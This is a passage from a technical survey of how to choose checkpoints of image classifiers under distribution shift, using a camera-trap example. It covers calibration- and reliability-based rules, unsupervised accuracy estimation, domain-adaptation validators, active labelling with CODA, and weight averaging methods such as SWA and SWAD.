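where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are correct, and conf_b their mean confidence. The *class-wise* version makes the same comparison for the probability assigned to each class, not only to the predicted one.

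Wald, Feder and colleagues connected calibration to performance on unseen domains in 2021. In Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that relies on colour and is trained on both source domains together predicts with about 85 per cent confidence. It is right 90 per cent of the time in one domain and 80 per cent in the other, so its confidence is off by five points in both. A classifier that relies on shape predicts with 75 per cent confidence and is right 75 per cent of the time in each domain. Selecting by calibration error therefore picks the shape classifier, even though the colour classifier is more accurate on the source domains. The error has to be computed separately for each domain, because the colour classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data.

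According to Liu and colleagues, Wald and colleagues set a minimum validation accuracy and, among the models that meet it, select the one with the lowest mean calibration error over the source domains. Wald and colleagues also recalibrate the candidates before comparing them.

The minimum accuracy is essential. When Liu and colleagues dropped it and chose the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error on OfficeHome, they selected step 0 in 94.4 per cent of runs, or 95.6 per cent when they used class-wise error. At step 0 the new output layer still has random weights, so the network gives each of the 65 classes a probability of roughly 1/65, or 1.5 per cent. Its accuracy is about the same, so it is well calibrated but useless. Mean target accuracy was 2.55 per cent with calibration error and 1.91 per cent with class-wise error.

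The collapse was less complete on PACS and TerraIncognita, perhaps because a random output layer is less likely to match the true class frequencies with only seven or ten classes. Class-wise error still chose step 0 in 41 per cent of runs on PACS and 29 per cent on TerraIncognita.

Negative log-likelihood avoids this problem. It is

−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of example i. A network that gives 1/65 to every class scores log 65, or about 4.17, and any model that usually puts most of its probability on the true class does much better. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest source value gave a mean target accuracy of 60.4 per cent on OfficeHome, about half a point below source validation.

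### Reliability among the most accurate checkpoints

Liu and colleagues' own rule, *accuracy-constrained reliability selection*, applies an accuracy filter within a single run:

1. Compute accuracy, negative log-likelihood and class-wise calibration error on each source validation set, and average each measure over the source domains.
2. Keep the checkpoints whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the run's best.
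3. Rescale both error measures among the remaining checkpoints, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A value m becomes (m − min)/(max − min).
4. Give each checkpoint the larger of its two rescaled errors, and choose the checkpoint with the smallest result. If several tie, take the one with the highest source accuracy, then the earliest.

The four checkpoints below are invented. The best accuracy is 91.0 per cent, so the cut-off is 90.5.

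| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Log-likelihood error | Calibration error | Rescaled errors | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2 | 0.30 | 0.010 | excluded | – |
| B | 90.6 | 0.34 | 0.020 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 90.8 | 0.36 | 0.014 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 91.0 | 0.42 | 0.018 | 1 and 0.67 | 1 |

The rule selects checkpoint C, while source validation would select D. Checkpoint A has the lowest errors of the four, but its accuracy is too low to qualify. Of the remaining three, B has the best log-likelihood but the worst calibration. The rule uses the larger of the two errors, so B's good log-likelihood can't make up for its poor calibration.

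Rescaling has a drawback when few checkpoints pass the filter. If only two remain and each is better on one measure, both get a score of 1, however small the differences. The choice then depends on source accuracy, or on a tiny constant that Liu and colleagues add to the denominator. In 32 of the 85 runs with exactly two eligible checkpoints, each checkpoint was better on one measure.

Liu and colleagues chose the two measures and the 0.5-point tolerance using source validation data from PACS, then evaluated the rule on 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The changes below are relative to source validation. The calibration errors come from a smoothed version that squares the gaps, and they are multiplied by 100.

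| Measure on the target | Mean change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Class-wise calibration error | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The rule therefore improved the probabilities slightly. The three average errors were about 4, 2.5 and 1 per cent lower than under source validation. The accuracy gain could be due to chance, although the mean change was positive for all five training methods on both benchmarks. On PACS, the mean change in accuracy was negative for four of the five methods.

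Averages also hide losses in individual runs. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule chose a different checkpoint than source validation did in 264. Target accuracy fell in 118 of these, and by at least one point in 76. The filter limits the loss of source accuracy but not the loss of target accuracy.

A developer who mainly wants better probabilities can use *temperature scaling*, which is simpler. It divides the model's raw class scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Liu and colleagues fitted that number on source data after selecting checkpoints by each rule. The mean negative log-likelihood on the target fell from 2.18 to 1.95 for source validation and from 2.19 to 1.97 for their own rule. Scaling improved the probabilities far more than the choice of rule did, and their rule had no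 advantage in log-likelihood after scaling.

### Random, earliest and last checkpoints

On PACS, source validation beat a random choice among near-tied checkpoints by only a third of a point, so a rule could beat source validation even if its criterion contributed little. Liu and colleagues compared their rule with the same random choice and with choosing the earliest checkpoint that passed the filter.

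| Choice on PACS | Target accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Highest source accuracy | 80.73 | 0.779 |
| Reliability rule | 80.55 | 0.773 |
| Random eligible checkpoint, on average | 80.39 | 0.802 |
| Earliest eligible checkpoint | 79.98 | 0.803 |

On PACS, the reliability rule was only 0.16 points more accurate than a random choice, even though it was developed on that dataset. Its lead in log-likelihood is clearer. The 0.21-point accuracy gain on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita can't be credited to reliability, because those datasets lack the same controls and a random choice from the same checkpoints might have gained as much.

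Choosing the earliest eligible checkpoint did worst, about three-quarters of a point below choosing by source validation. A checkpoint can reach nearly the best source accuracy while its target accuracy is still improving, which would be a reason not to stop as soon as source accuracy levels off.

Taking the last checkpoint is simpler still, though Liu and colleagues did not include it. It needs no validation set, so the developer could also train on the 20 per cent of source data that would otherwise go to validation. But she would have to fix the length of training in advance, and the run might end at a low point in a swing. The last checkpoint is safer if the learning rate falls close to zero by the end, because the final checkpoints then barely differ.

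Choosing the last checkpoint would often give a different model from source validation. On OfficeHome and PACS, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy came, on average, just after the middle of the 5,000 steps, so source validation must have chosen an earlier checkpoint than the last in at least 47 per cent of the runs. It is still unknown which choice was better on the target, but the saved accuracies could be used to find out without further training.

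### The shape of the features

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, choose checkpoints by how the model arranges source images in its feature space. They take 100 source validation images per class and record the features just before the output layer. Within each class, they link two images if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. They then compute three quantities from the resulting networks of links and average them over the classes:

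- *Torsion* is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. It is related to the number of ways to connect all the images without forming a loop, and a low value is meant to indicate a simple, coherent class.
- *Curvature* compares the neighbourhoods of two linked images. It is positive when the neighbourhoods are closer together than the images themselves.
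- The *defect score* summarises loops and disconnected pieces.

The final score is a weighted sum of these quantities, a term for disagreement between torsion and curvature, and the product of that term and the defect score. A lower score is better, and no weight can be negative. The weights are trained without target data to keep the score nearly constant when the features are rotated or slightly disturbed, and to raise it when the labels or features are shuffled. This assumes that tidy classes in the source data indicate robustness on other domains.

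In the main test, Hazratian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and saved 21 checkpoints, one every ten epochs. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes, the checkpoint chosen using the score was the most accurate of the 21, at 89.75 per cent. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.945.

Torsion alone, with a correlation of −0.913, selected a checkpoint as accurate as the one selected by combining torsion with the other measures using learned weights. The two rules also selected equally accurate checkpoints on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. Their regret rose from zero at the mildest level to 0.42 points at the most severe. The other measures and the learned weights improved the ranking of the checkpoints but did not lead to a more accurate selection.

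Hazratian and colleagues tested the training objective without its requirement that the score stay constant under harmless changes, and the selected accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 92.536 to 70.546 per cent. This drop may not show that the requirement is essential, because the altered rule probably selected the same checkpoint as the full score, with its accuracy read off at a different severity. The experiment pooled all five severities, and the score uses only source data, so a checkpoint has the same score at every severity. The full score's choice also achieves exactly 70.546 per cent at the highest severity.

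The selection tests compare the score only with its own components and fixed combinations of them, not with choosing by source accuracy or taking the last checkpoint. Either method might have done as well as the score, because the 21 candidates included some that were far from fully trained. Curvature alone selected one of these, with an accuracy of 71.25 per cent. When accuracy rises through most of a run, any measure that changes steadily with training will correlate with accuracy.

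Hazratian and colleagues found this problem on OGBN-Arxiv, where a model classifies scientific papers and the test papers come from later years. One measure of loops had a correlation of 0.94 with test accuracy, but only 0.37 after they controlled for training epoch and validation accuracy. With the same controls, the correlation for a measure of connectedness fell from 0.96 to −0.29. The CIFAR-10 correlations lack these controls, so they don't show whether the score could be used to choose among the late, nearly tied checkpoints of a run like the one at L38.

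## Selection rules that use unlabelled target data

Suppose the new camera at L38 has taken its first 1,000 photographs. Training is over and nobody has labelled them, but the biologist can run every saved checkpoint on them to see how confident each one is at L38 and where the checkpoints disagree. A source-only score like that of Hazratian and colleagues doesn't use this information, so it would rank the checkpoints the same way for any new location.

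### What the photographs leave open

Selection rules that use unlabelled target data can show where two checkpoints disagree, but they cannot guarantee choosing the better one. If the checkpoints disagree about 120 of the 1,000 photographs, either could be right about all 120, depending on the true labels. The photographs would be the same in both cases, as would any confidences or clusters computed from them, so they cannot show which checkpoint is better. Source-only rules have the same limitation.

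Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy. Doing so also requires assumptions about the shift that fix how target inputs relate to labels. They also show that two common assumptions can imply different target accuracies for the same data.

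An invented example shows that the choice of model can depend on which kind of shift is assumed. The source data has equal numbers of coyotes and bobcats, and 80 per cent of the coyotes but 20 per cent of the bobcats appear in dark photographs. At L38, 740 of the 1,000 photographs are dark. Under *covariate shift*, a dark or light photograph is as likely to show a coyote as it was in the source data, so 80 per cent of the dark photographs and 20 per cent of the light ones show coyotes, 644 in all. Under *label shift*, each species is as likely to appear in a dark photograph as before, but the mix of species changes. It would then take 900 coyotes to produce 740 dark photographs.

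| Model | Accuracy under covariate shift | Accuracy under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts coyote if dark, bobcat if light | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Always predicts coyote | 64.4% | 90.0% |

The unlabelled photographs fit both assumptions equally well, so the biologist has to bring in other knowledge, such as which animals live near L38.

### Confidence thresholds

Estimating a model's target accuracy without target labels is known as *unsupervised accuracy estimation*. Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has three steps:

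1. Record the model's confidence in its prediction for each source validation image.
2. Set a threshold so that the share of these images below it equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Take the share of target images above the threshold as the estimated target accuracy.

A checkpoint with 90 per cent accuracy on 2,000 validation images makes 200 errors, so the threshold goes just above the 200 lowest confidences. If 720 of the 1,000 photographs from L38 lie above it, the estimated accuracy there is 72 per cent. The method assumes only that the number of images below the threshold equals the number of errors on the target, as it does on the source, even if the low-confidence images are not the misclassified ones.

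Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for a simple linear classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue, if the target differs from the source only in how often the cue misleads. Suppose the background is misleading in 20 per cent of the source images, and the checkpoint gets half of those wrong and all the others right. The low-confidence images come from the same 20 per cent, because the animal and the background suggest different classes in those images. If the background is misleading in 56 per cent of the photographs at L38, errors and low-confidence images both rise from 10 to 28 per cent, and the accuracy estimate of 72 per cent is correct. But if the animals themselves also become harder to recognise, the estimate can be too high.

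With negative entropy (defined below) as the confidence score and temperature scaling on the source, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 points on natural variants of ImageNet. The average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets whose target images showed new subtypes of the training classes.

In these tests, Garg and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the target dataset, so they show that ATC can rank targets by how hard they are for a model, but not that it can rank checkpoints on one target. The biologist could compute a separate threshold and estimate for each checkpoint and pick the checkpoint with the highest estimate. Whether that works depends on how the errors in the estimates vary between checkpoints. If two checkpoints have true accuracies of 45 and 41 per cent, estimates of 55 and 51 rank them correctly even though both are ten points too high. Estimates of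 43 and 44 are closer to the true accuracies but rank the checkpoints wrongly.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared ATC across many models in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. ATC was generally inaccurate for models with low target accuracy, so its errors vary with model quality. Its average error on iWildCam, a camera-trap photo dataset, was 12.1 points.

### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues' method uses *agreement*, the share of images on which two models make the same prediction. They first transform accuracy and agreement with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. When source and target accuracy then lie close to a straight line across many neural networks, source and target agreement usually lie close to the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so one can estimate that line from unlabelled images.

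The simpler of their two estimators fits the slope a and intercept b to the agreements, then computes

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a source accuracy of 90 per cent gives an estimate of 70 per cent, and 91 per cent gives about 72. As long as a is positive, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy also gets the highest estimate, so this version selects the same checkpoint as source validation, however accurate its estimates are.

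The second estimator can change the order. For models i and j, let sᵢ and sⱼ be their transformed source accuracies, vᵢ and vⱼ their unknown transformed target accuracies, and Sᵢⱼ and Tᵢⱼ their transformed agreements on source and target. Then

(vᵢ + vⱼ)/2 = Tᵢⱼ + a[(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − Sᵢⱼ].

With three or more models, least squares over all pairs gives an estimate of each model's target accuracy. Among checkpoints with the same source accuracy, one gets a higher estimate if it agrees with the other models more on the target data than their agreement on the source data would predict.

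Baek and colleagues tested this estimator on checkpoints from a single run. They saved a ResNet-18 every five epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 every epoch on ImageNet. The estimator's average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, the equivalent new test set for ImageNet. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two late checkpoints. On both shifts, source accuracy also predicts target accuracy almost perfectly across separately trained models, so source validation is already a reasonable guide.

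The method gives a developer reason to distrust source accuracy when the line fits agreement poorly. On iWildCam, the line explained 74 per cent of the variation in target accuracy and 42 per cent of the variation in target agreement, compared with over 99 per cent for both on a set of satellite images. A good fit over a whole run is less reassuring, because late checkpoints with nearly equal source accuracy lie at almost the same point on the line.

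Ensemble-based validation (EnsV) averages all candidates' predicted probabilities for each target image, then selects the candidate that agrees best with this average. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) used EnsV to choose hyperparameters and training epochs.

EnsV assumes that the average is more accurate than most of the candidates. It can score individual checkpoints, but checkpoints from one run may share many errors. If 40 of 51 checkpoints misclassify the bobcats on the new hillside as coyotes, the average will probably do the same, and EnsV will favour one of those 40.

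### Validators from domain adaptation

Researchers in unsupervised domain adaptation, who train on unlabelled target data, have developed other scores for choosing a model, called *validators*. One kind reweights the source validation set to resemble the target. Each source image x receives the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), where p_T and p_S are the image densities in the target and source.

Suppose 20 per cent of the source photographs were taken at night, compared with 60 per cent of the photographs at L38. Night photographs then get a weight of 3, and day photographs a weight of 0.5.

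| Checkpoint | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Source accuracy | Reweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| B | 93% | 76% | 89.6% | 82.8% |

Source validation selects A, and the reweighted accuracy selects B. Reweighting can rank checkpoints of one run if the covariate shift assumption holds and the source contains every kind of image found in the target. No photograph from the pilot cameras shows the hillside at L38, so reweighting cannot measure a checkpoint's accuracy there.

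The two densities are unknown in practice, so *Deep embedded validation* (DEV) trains a classifier to tell source from target images and derives the weights from its probabilities. It then applies the weights to the validation losses and corrects for chance variation in the weights. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that this correction can make the score extremely large. Their variant, DEVN, divides the weights by the largest one before computing the correction. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023) also uses an estimated density ratio, but to combine all the candidate models instead of selecting one.

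Other validators use only the model's predictions. The *entropy* of a prediction with class probabilities p₁ to p_C is −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest mean entropy on the target assumes that confident checkpoints are accurate. But a checkpoint that assigns every image to the same class with probability 1 also has a mean entropy of 0, the best possible score.

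The *nuclear norm* addresses that failure. It is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has one row per image and one column per class. A higher value is better. Here are both scores for three sets of predictions on four images.

| Predictions | Mean entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Four certain coyotes | 0 | 2.00 |
| Two certain coyotes, two certain bobcats | 0 | 2.83 |
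| 50 per cent for each animal, four times | 0.69 | 1.41 |

The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are confident and spread over the classes. If 900 of 1,000 photographs from L38 show coyotes, selecting by the norm can favour a checkpoint that predicts too many bobcats. Swapping the two animals in every prediction would change neither score.

Clustering scores also use the features. ClassAMI, one of Musgrave and colleagues' proposals, clusters the images by their features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. *Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) is high when each target image has many close neighbours in feature space. Both scores assume that images of the same class lie close together. SND also gives a high score to a model that has collapsed all images into a single cluster.

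*Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) describes *reverse validation*, in which the developer labels the target images with the model's own predictions, trains a second model on them and tests it on the labelled source images. Each candidate requires another training run, so developers normally use this method to compare whole runs. Comparing 51 checkpoints would take 51 additional training runs.

### Large comparisons

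Musgrave and colleagues compared these scores on one million checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms and 31 source-target pairs. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They judged each score by its weighted Spearman correlation with accuracy, which gives more weight to checkpoints where either is high. In one OfficeHome task, entropy had an unweighted correlation of 0.85 but a weighted one of 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40 to 70 per cent had almost the same entropy.

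The table shows the best variant of each validator, averaged over the 18 tasks from OfficeHome and Office31, a smaller set of office objects.

| Validator | Mean weighted correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy | 0.87 |
| DEVN | 0.81 |
| ClassAMI | 0.76 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.47 |
| DEV | 0.30 |
| SND | −0.75 |

On a 126-class version of DomainNet, the nuclear norm did best. Source validation did worse there partly because it ranked the unadapted starting model above all the adapted ones. Even with the best validator for each algorithm, average accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points below the oracle's.

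These correlations cover all runs for a task, including those with poor hyperparameters, so a high correlation may only mean that a validator separates failed runs from successful ones. The models had also trained on the target images, and one of the ten algorithms maximises the nuclear norm directly.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports regret instead. On the 126-class DomainNet, each of the 12 tasks had 200 candidates, with 20 checkpoints from each of ten adaptation algorithms. On iWildCam, the candidates were checkpoints saved every epoch from ERM and three other methods that train without target data. The paper's method, CODA, normally requires some target labels, but its starting estimate uses only each model's agreement with the consensus of all the models.

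| Rule | Mean regret, DomainNet | Worst of the 12 tasks | Regret, iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| DEV | 17.5 | 49.3 | – |
| Entropy | 4.4 | 9.1 | – |
| Nuclear norm | 4.9 | 8.5 | – |
| EnsV | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| CODA without labels | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

On average, the two consensus rules did better than source validation, and the scores computed from each model alone did worse. The iWildCam result is the most relevant to the biologist because it used camera-trap photographs and models trained without target data. EnsV lost nine points less than source validation there. But Kay and colleagues included iWildCam because source validation lost more than a point on it, so the benefit on a typical dataset should be smaller.

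On TerraIncognita, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selected its adapted models by nuclear norm and reported an average gain of 12.4 per cent over the best competing method, although the competitors chose their models with target labels. The rule therefore did not ruin a strong adaptation method, but the comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the rule lost.

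None of these experiments tests how well a rule chooses among near-tied checkpoints from one ordinary training run. Such a test would need no further training if saved checkpoints and a benchmark's target images were available. An experimenter could keep the checkpoints within half a point of each run's best source accuracy and compare EnsV's regret with that of a random choice.

### What a few target labels add

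If the biologist can label some photographs, she should start with those on which her candidate checkpoints disagree. She might label the 120 of 1,000 photographs on which the two checkpoints disagree and find that the first is right on 66, the second on 42 and neither on 12. The first is then 2.4 percentage points more accurate over all 1,000. Labelling the other 880 would not change that difference, because both checkpoints make the same prediction on each of them.

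For future photographs from L38, the paired standard error of that difference is about 1.0 point. If she had labelled 120 photographs at random, only about 14 would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been about 3.0 points.

CODA extends this idea to many models. It estimates how often each model confuses each pair of classes, and uses these estimates to compute the probability that each model is the best. It then requests the label that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates and repeats. The table shows mean regret, in points, on four tasks with real-world shifts. With random labelling, the chosen model was the one with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

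| Task | Random, 50 labels | CODA, 50 labels | Random, 100 labels | CODA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On iWildCam, labelling 50 randomly chosen examples reduced regret to 2.1 points, compared with 9.8 for source validation. EnsV did as well with no labels as CODA did with 100, but a developer without labels couldn't have known that EnsV would work well on this dataset.

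CODA's weakness is unbalanced classes. On the language task CoLA, its regret rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56.0 after 100 because it had switched to a model that always predicts the same class. Classes in wildlife photographs are often unbalanced too, although CODA handled the imbalance in iWildCam. The biologist could guard against such a switch by checking the checkpoint CODA selects on a few randomly chosen photographs.

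With very few labels, it may be safer to keep a default choice unless the evidence against it is firm. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, build this into a system that adapts medical models to a new hospital, sometimes with only one to six patients who have the condition. They combine several adapted models with weights

w = ρw* + (1 − ρ)w₀,

where w* is the combination that the labelled patients favour and w₀ puts all the weight on a default. The value of ρ, between 0 and 1, depends on the number of patients with the condition, how often the new combination wins when they resample the data, and whether its advantage survives the removal of any one such patient. If the data can't support a comparison, ρ is 0 and the default stands.

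Wang and colleagues tested the system on six prediction tasks at a new intensive-care unit, with 64 labelled patients for each task. On average, the system had a 0.701 probability of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it, compared with 0.656 for the best competing method. They also used these patients to train the models and developed the system on this hospital's data, so the gain does not isolate the effect of better selection.

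The biologist could default to the checkpoint from source validation and replace it only if another checkpoint's lead holds up under the same kind of check. Wang and colleagues count patients rather than recordings because recordings from one patient resemble each other. She should likewise count separate animal visits rather than photographs. She should also keep some labelled visits out of the selection if she wants an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy at L38.

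## Averaging the weights of one training run

Every rule so far selects one of the saved checkpoints. A developer can instead average the weights from many training steps. This produces a single new model of the same size and requires no target data.

The *online model* is the set of weights that the optimiser is updating, and the *averaged model* is the mean of those weights over many steps. Averaging does not change training, because each step still starts from the online weights. The methods below differ mainly in which steps they include in the mean.

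### Snapshots and dense averages

*Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, works as follows:

1. Train until the model has largely converged.
2. Continue with a high constant learning rate, or one that rises and falls in cycles, so that the weights keep moving.
3. Save the weights every c steps, starting at step m, and take the mean of the k + 1 snapshots:

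w_SWA = (1/(k + 1)) Σᵢ w₍ₘ₊ᵢ꜀₎, with i from 0 to k.

*SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) took a snapshot at the end of each epoch. Cha and colleagues saw two drawbacks in using SWA for domain generalisation. It usually averages fewer than ten snapshots, which gives a rough estimate of the centre of a region with millions of dimensions. Models also begin to overfit small datasets such as PACS and VLCS within a few epochs, so the late snapshots may be poor.

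SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every step between a start and an end. It chooses both from the online model's validation loss on the source domains, using the settings Nₛ, Nₑ and r. Let Lⱼ be the loss at the j-th measurement.

- The start s is the first measurement with the lowest loss among itself and the next Nₛ − 1 measurements.
- The end is the first later measurement at which that loss and the next Nₑ − 1 losses all exceed rLₛ. If this never happens, averaging continues to the last step.

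Cha and colleagues set Nₛ to 3 and Nₑ to 6. They set r to 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other benchmarks. They measured the loss every 50 steps on VLCS, every 500 on DomainNet and every 100 on the other benchmarks. Here is an invented run with r = 1.3, in which all losses between steps 500 and 1,600 are below 0.49.

| Step | Validation loss | Step | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 1,800 | 0.50 |
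| 200 | 0.45 | 1,900 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 2,100 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 2,200 | 0.55 |
| 1,600 | 0.51 | 2,300 | 0.54 |
| 1,700 | 0.48 | | |

Averaging starts at step 300, because the loss there, 0.38, is lower than the next two losses. The limit for ending it is 1.3 × 0.38 = 0.494. The loss exceeds this limit at step 1,600 but falls back below it at step 1,700. From step 1,800, six losses in a row are above the limit, so SWAD averages the weights from steps 300 to 1,800.

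The rule can identify the start and end points only several measurements after they occur. An implementation can therefore store the mean weights for each stretch between measurements, then combine the means from start to end once both points are known.

Cha and colleagues compared several choices of which training steps to average on PACS and VLCS, all with a constant learning rate. The table shows mean target accuracy over three runs, with standard errors between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

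| Steps averaged | Frequency | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 5,000 | every 100 steps | 86.5 | 76.7 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | every step | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| SWAD's start to 5,000 | every step | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| SWAD's start to SWAD's end | every 100 steps | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| SWAD's start to SWAD's end | every step | 87.1 | 78.9 |
| Interval with the best source validation accuracy | every step | 86.2 | 78.6 |

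Averaging every step made little difference over the last 1,000 steps but helped more over SWAD's longer interval. The end rule made no difference on PACS and added 1.3 points on VLCS. The last row is from a search for the interval whose average did best on the source validation set. On PACS, it scored 0.9 points lower than SWAD. Searching over many averages reintroduces the problem of choosing a model by source accuracy.

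### A running mean from step 100

Arpit and colleagues replace the start and end rules with a simple moving average. With wₜ for the online weights at step t and w̄ₜ for the averaged weights, w̄ₜ = wₜ up to step t₀, and after that

w̄ₜ = ((t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1)) w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1/(t − t₀ + 1)) wₜ.

This is the plain mean of all the weights from step t₀ to step t. It needs storage for only one extra copy of the weights, and the update takes very little time compared with a training step. Arpit and colleagues set t₀ to 100 and use the procedure below:

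1. Train for 100 steps and copy the weights into the average.
2. Update the average after every further training step.
3. At regular intervals, measure the *averaged* model's accuracy on the source validation set and save its weights.
4. Install the averaged model with the highest source accuracy.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because training software normally validates the online model. At step 3,100, the online weights make up only 1/3,001 of the average. Someone who validates the online model but uses the average from the same step is choosing an average by the accuracy of different weights. SWAD validates the online model only to find where the averaging interval starts and ends. It then returns a single average, so there are no averages to choose between.

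Arpit and colleagues tested when to start averaging, using runs of 10,000 steps on PACS and TerraIncognita. Between step 500 and step 8,000, later starts tended to give lower target accuracy. Starting at step 0 was slightly worse than starting at step 100, which they attribute to the high initial loss. Averaging every 10 or 100 steps worked about as well as averaging every step, but averaging every 1,000 steps clearly lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita. All these runs started from pretrained weights. A network that starts from random weights changes far more in its early steps, so step 100 may be too early to start averaging it.

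An *exponential moving average* gives recent weights more influence:

vₜ = λvₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)wₜ,

where λ, the decay, is slightly below 1. The weights from j steps ago have a share of (1 − λ)λʲ in the average. With λ = 0.99, half of the total share belongs to the latest 69 steps. With λ = 0.999, it takes 693 steps to reach half, but the starting weights still have a share of 90 per cent after 100 steps.

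Cha and colleagues tried λ = 0.99 on PACS and measured 85.5 per cent target accuracy, not significantly different from the 85.3 for ERM. In the same comparison, SWA reached 85.9 and SWAD 87.1. The gain may be small because this λ averages over only about a hundred steps, too few to smooth out rises and falls in target accuracy that last several hundred. The result comes from one decay on one dataset, so it is little evidence about longer averages of this kind.

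### Batch-normalisation statistics

Averaging the weights can ruin a network that uses batch normalisation, as ResNet-50 does. During training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each feature in the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running estimates of these statistics to use at prediction time. These estimates come from the online model's features, so they may not fit the averaged model, which produces different features.

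Suppose a feature is wx, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and w is 2 at one checkpoint and 4 at another. The feature's variance is then 4 at the first checkpoint and 16 at the second. The averaged weight is 3, so the true variance is 9. Normalising with the first checkpoint's stored variance of 4 gives the feature a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Averaging the stored variances gives 10, which is closer to 9 but still wrong. Errors like this can build up over dozens of layers.

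Arpit and colleagues and Cha and colleagues avoid the mismatch by freezing the statistics at their pretrained values during training and prediction, so every checkpoint has the same ones. If the statistics changed during training, the developer has to recompute them for the averaged weights. She loads those weights, resets the statistics and passes source training images through the network without updating any weights. With the moving average, she should do this before each validation, or the mismatch will distort the accuracies she compares.

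Liu and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this step in 180 runs on OfficeHome, using a version of SWAD that averages saved checkpoints. Target accuracy was 62.62 per cent when they recomputed the statistics from 500 batches of source images, and 48.36 per cent when they kept the statistics of the first checkpoint in the average. Without recomputation, the mean negative log-likelihood rose from 2.00 to more than 9,500, although the median was only 1.99. Sixteen of the 180 runs had values above 100, so a developer who tested the shortcut on a few runs might not notice the problem.

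### Why averaging weights resembles averaging outputs

For a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. In the earlier example with the score x₁ + w₂x₂, target accuracy is 100 per cent while w₂ is below 0.5 and falls to 50 per cent above it. Suppose w₂ takes these values at six successive steps:

| Step | Online w₂ | Online target accuracy | Mean of w₂ so far | Averaged model's target accuracy |
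|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.45 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.48 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.44 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.47 | 100% |

The averaged model is steady, and here it is also as good as the best checkpoint. But if w₂ had swung between 0.4 and 0.7, its mean would have settled near 0.55, on the wrong side of the threshold, and target accuracy would have settled near 50 per cent.

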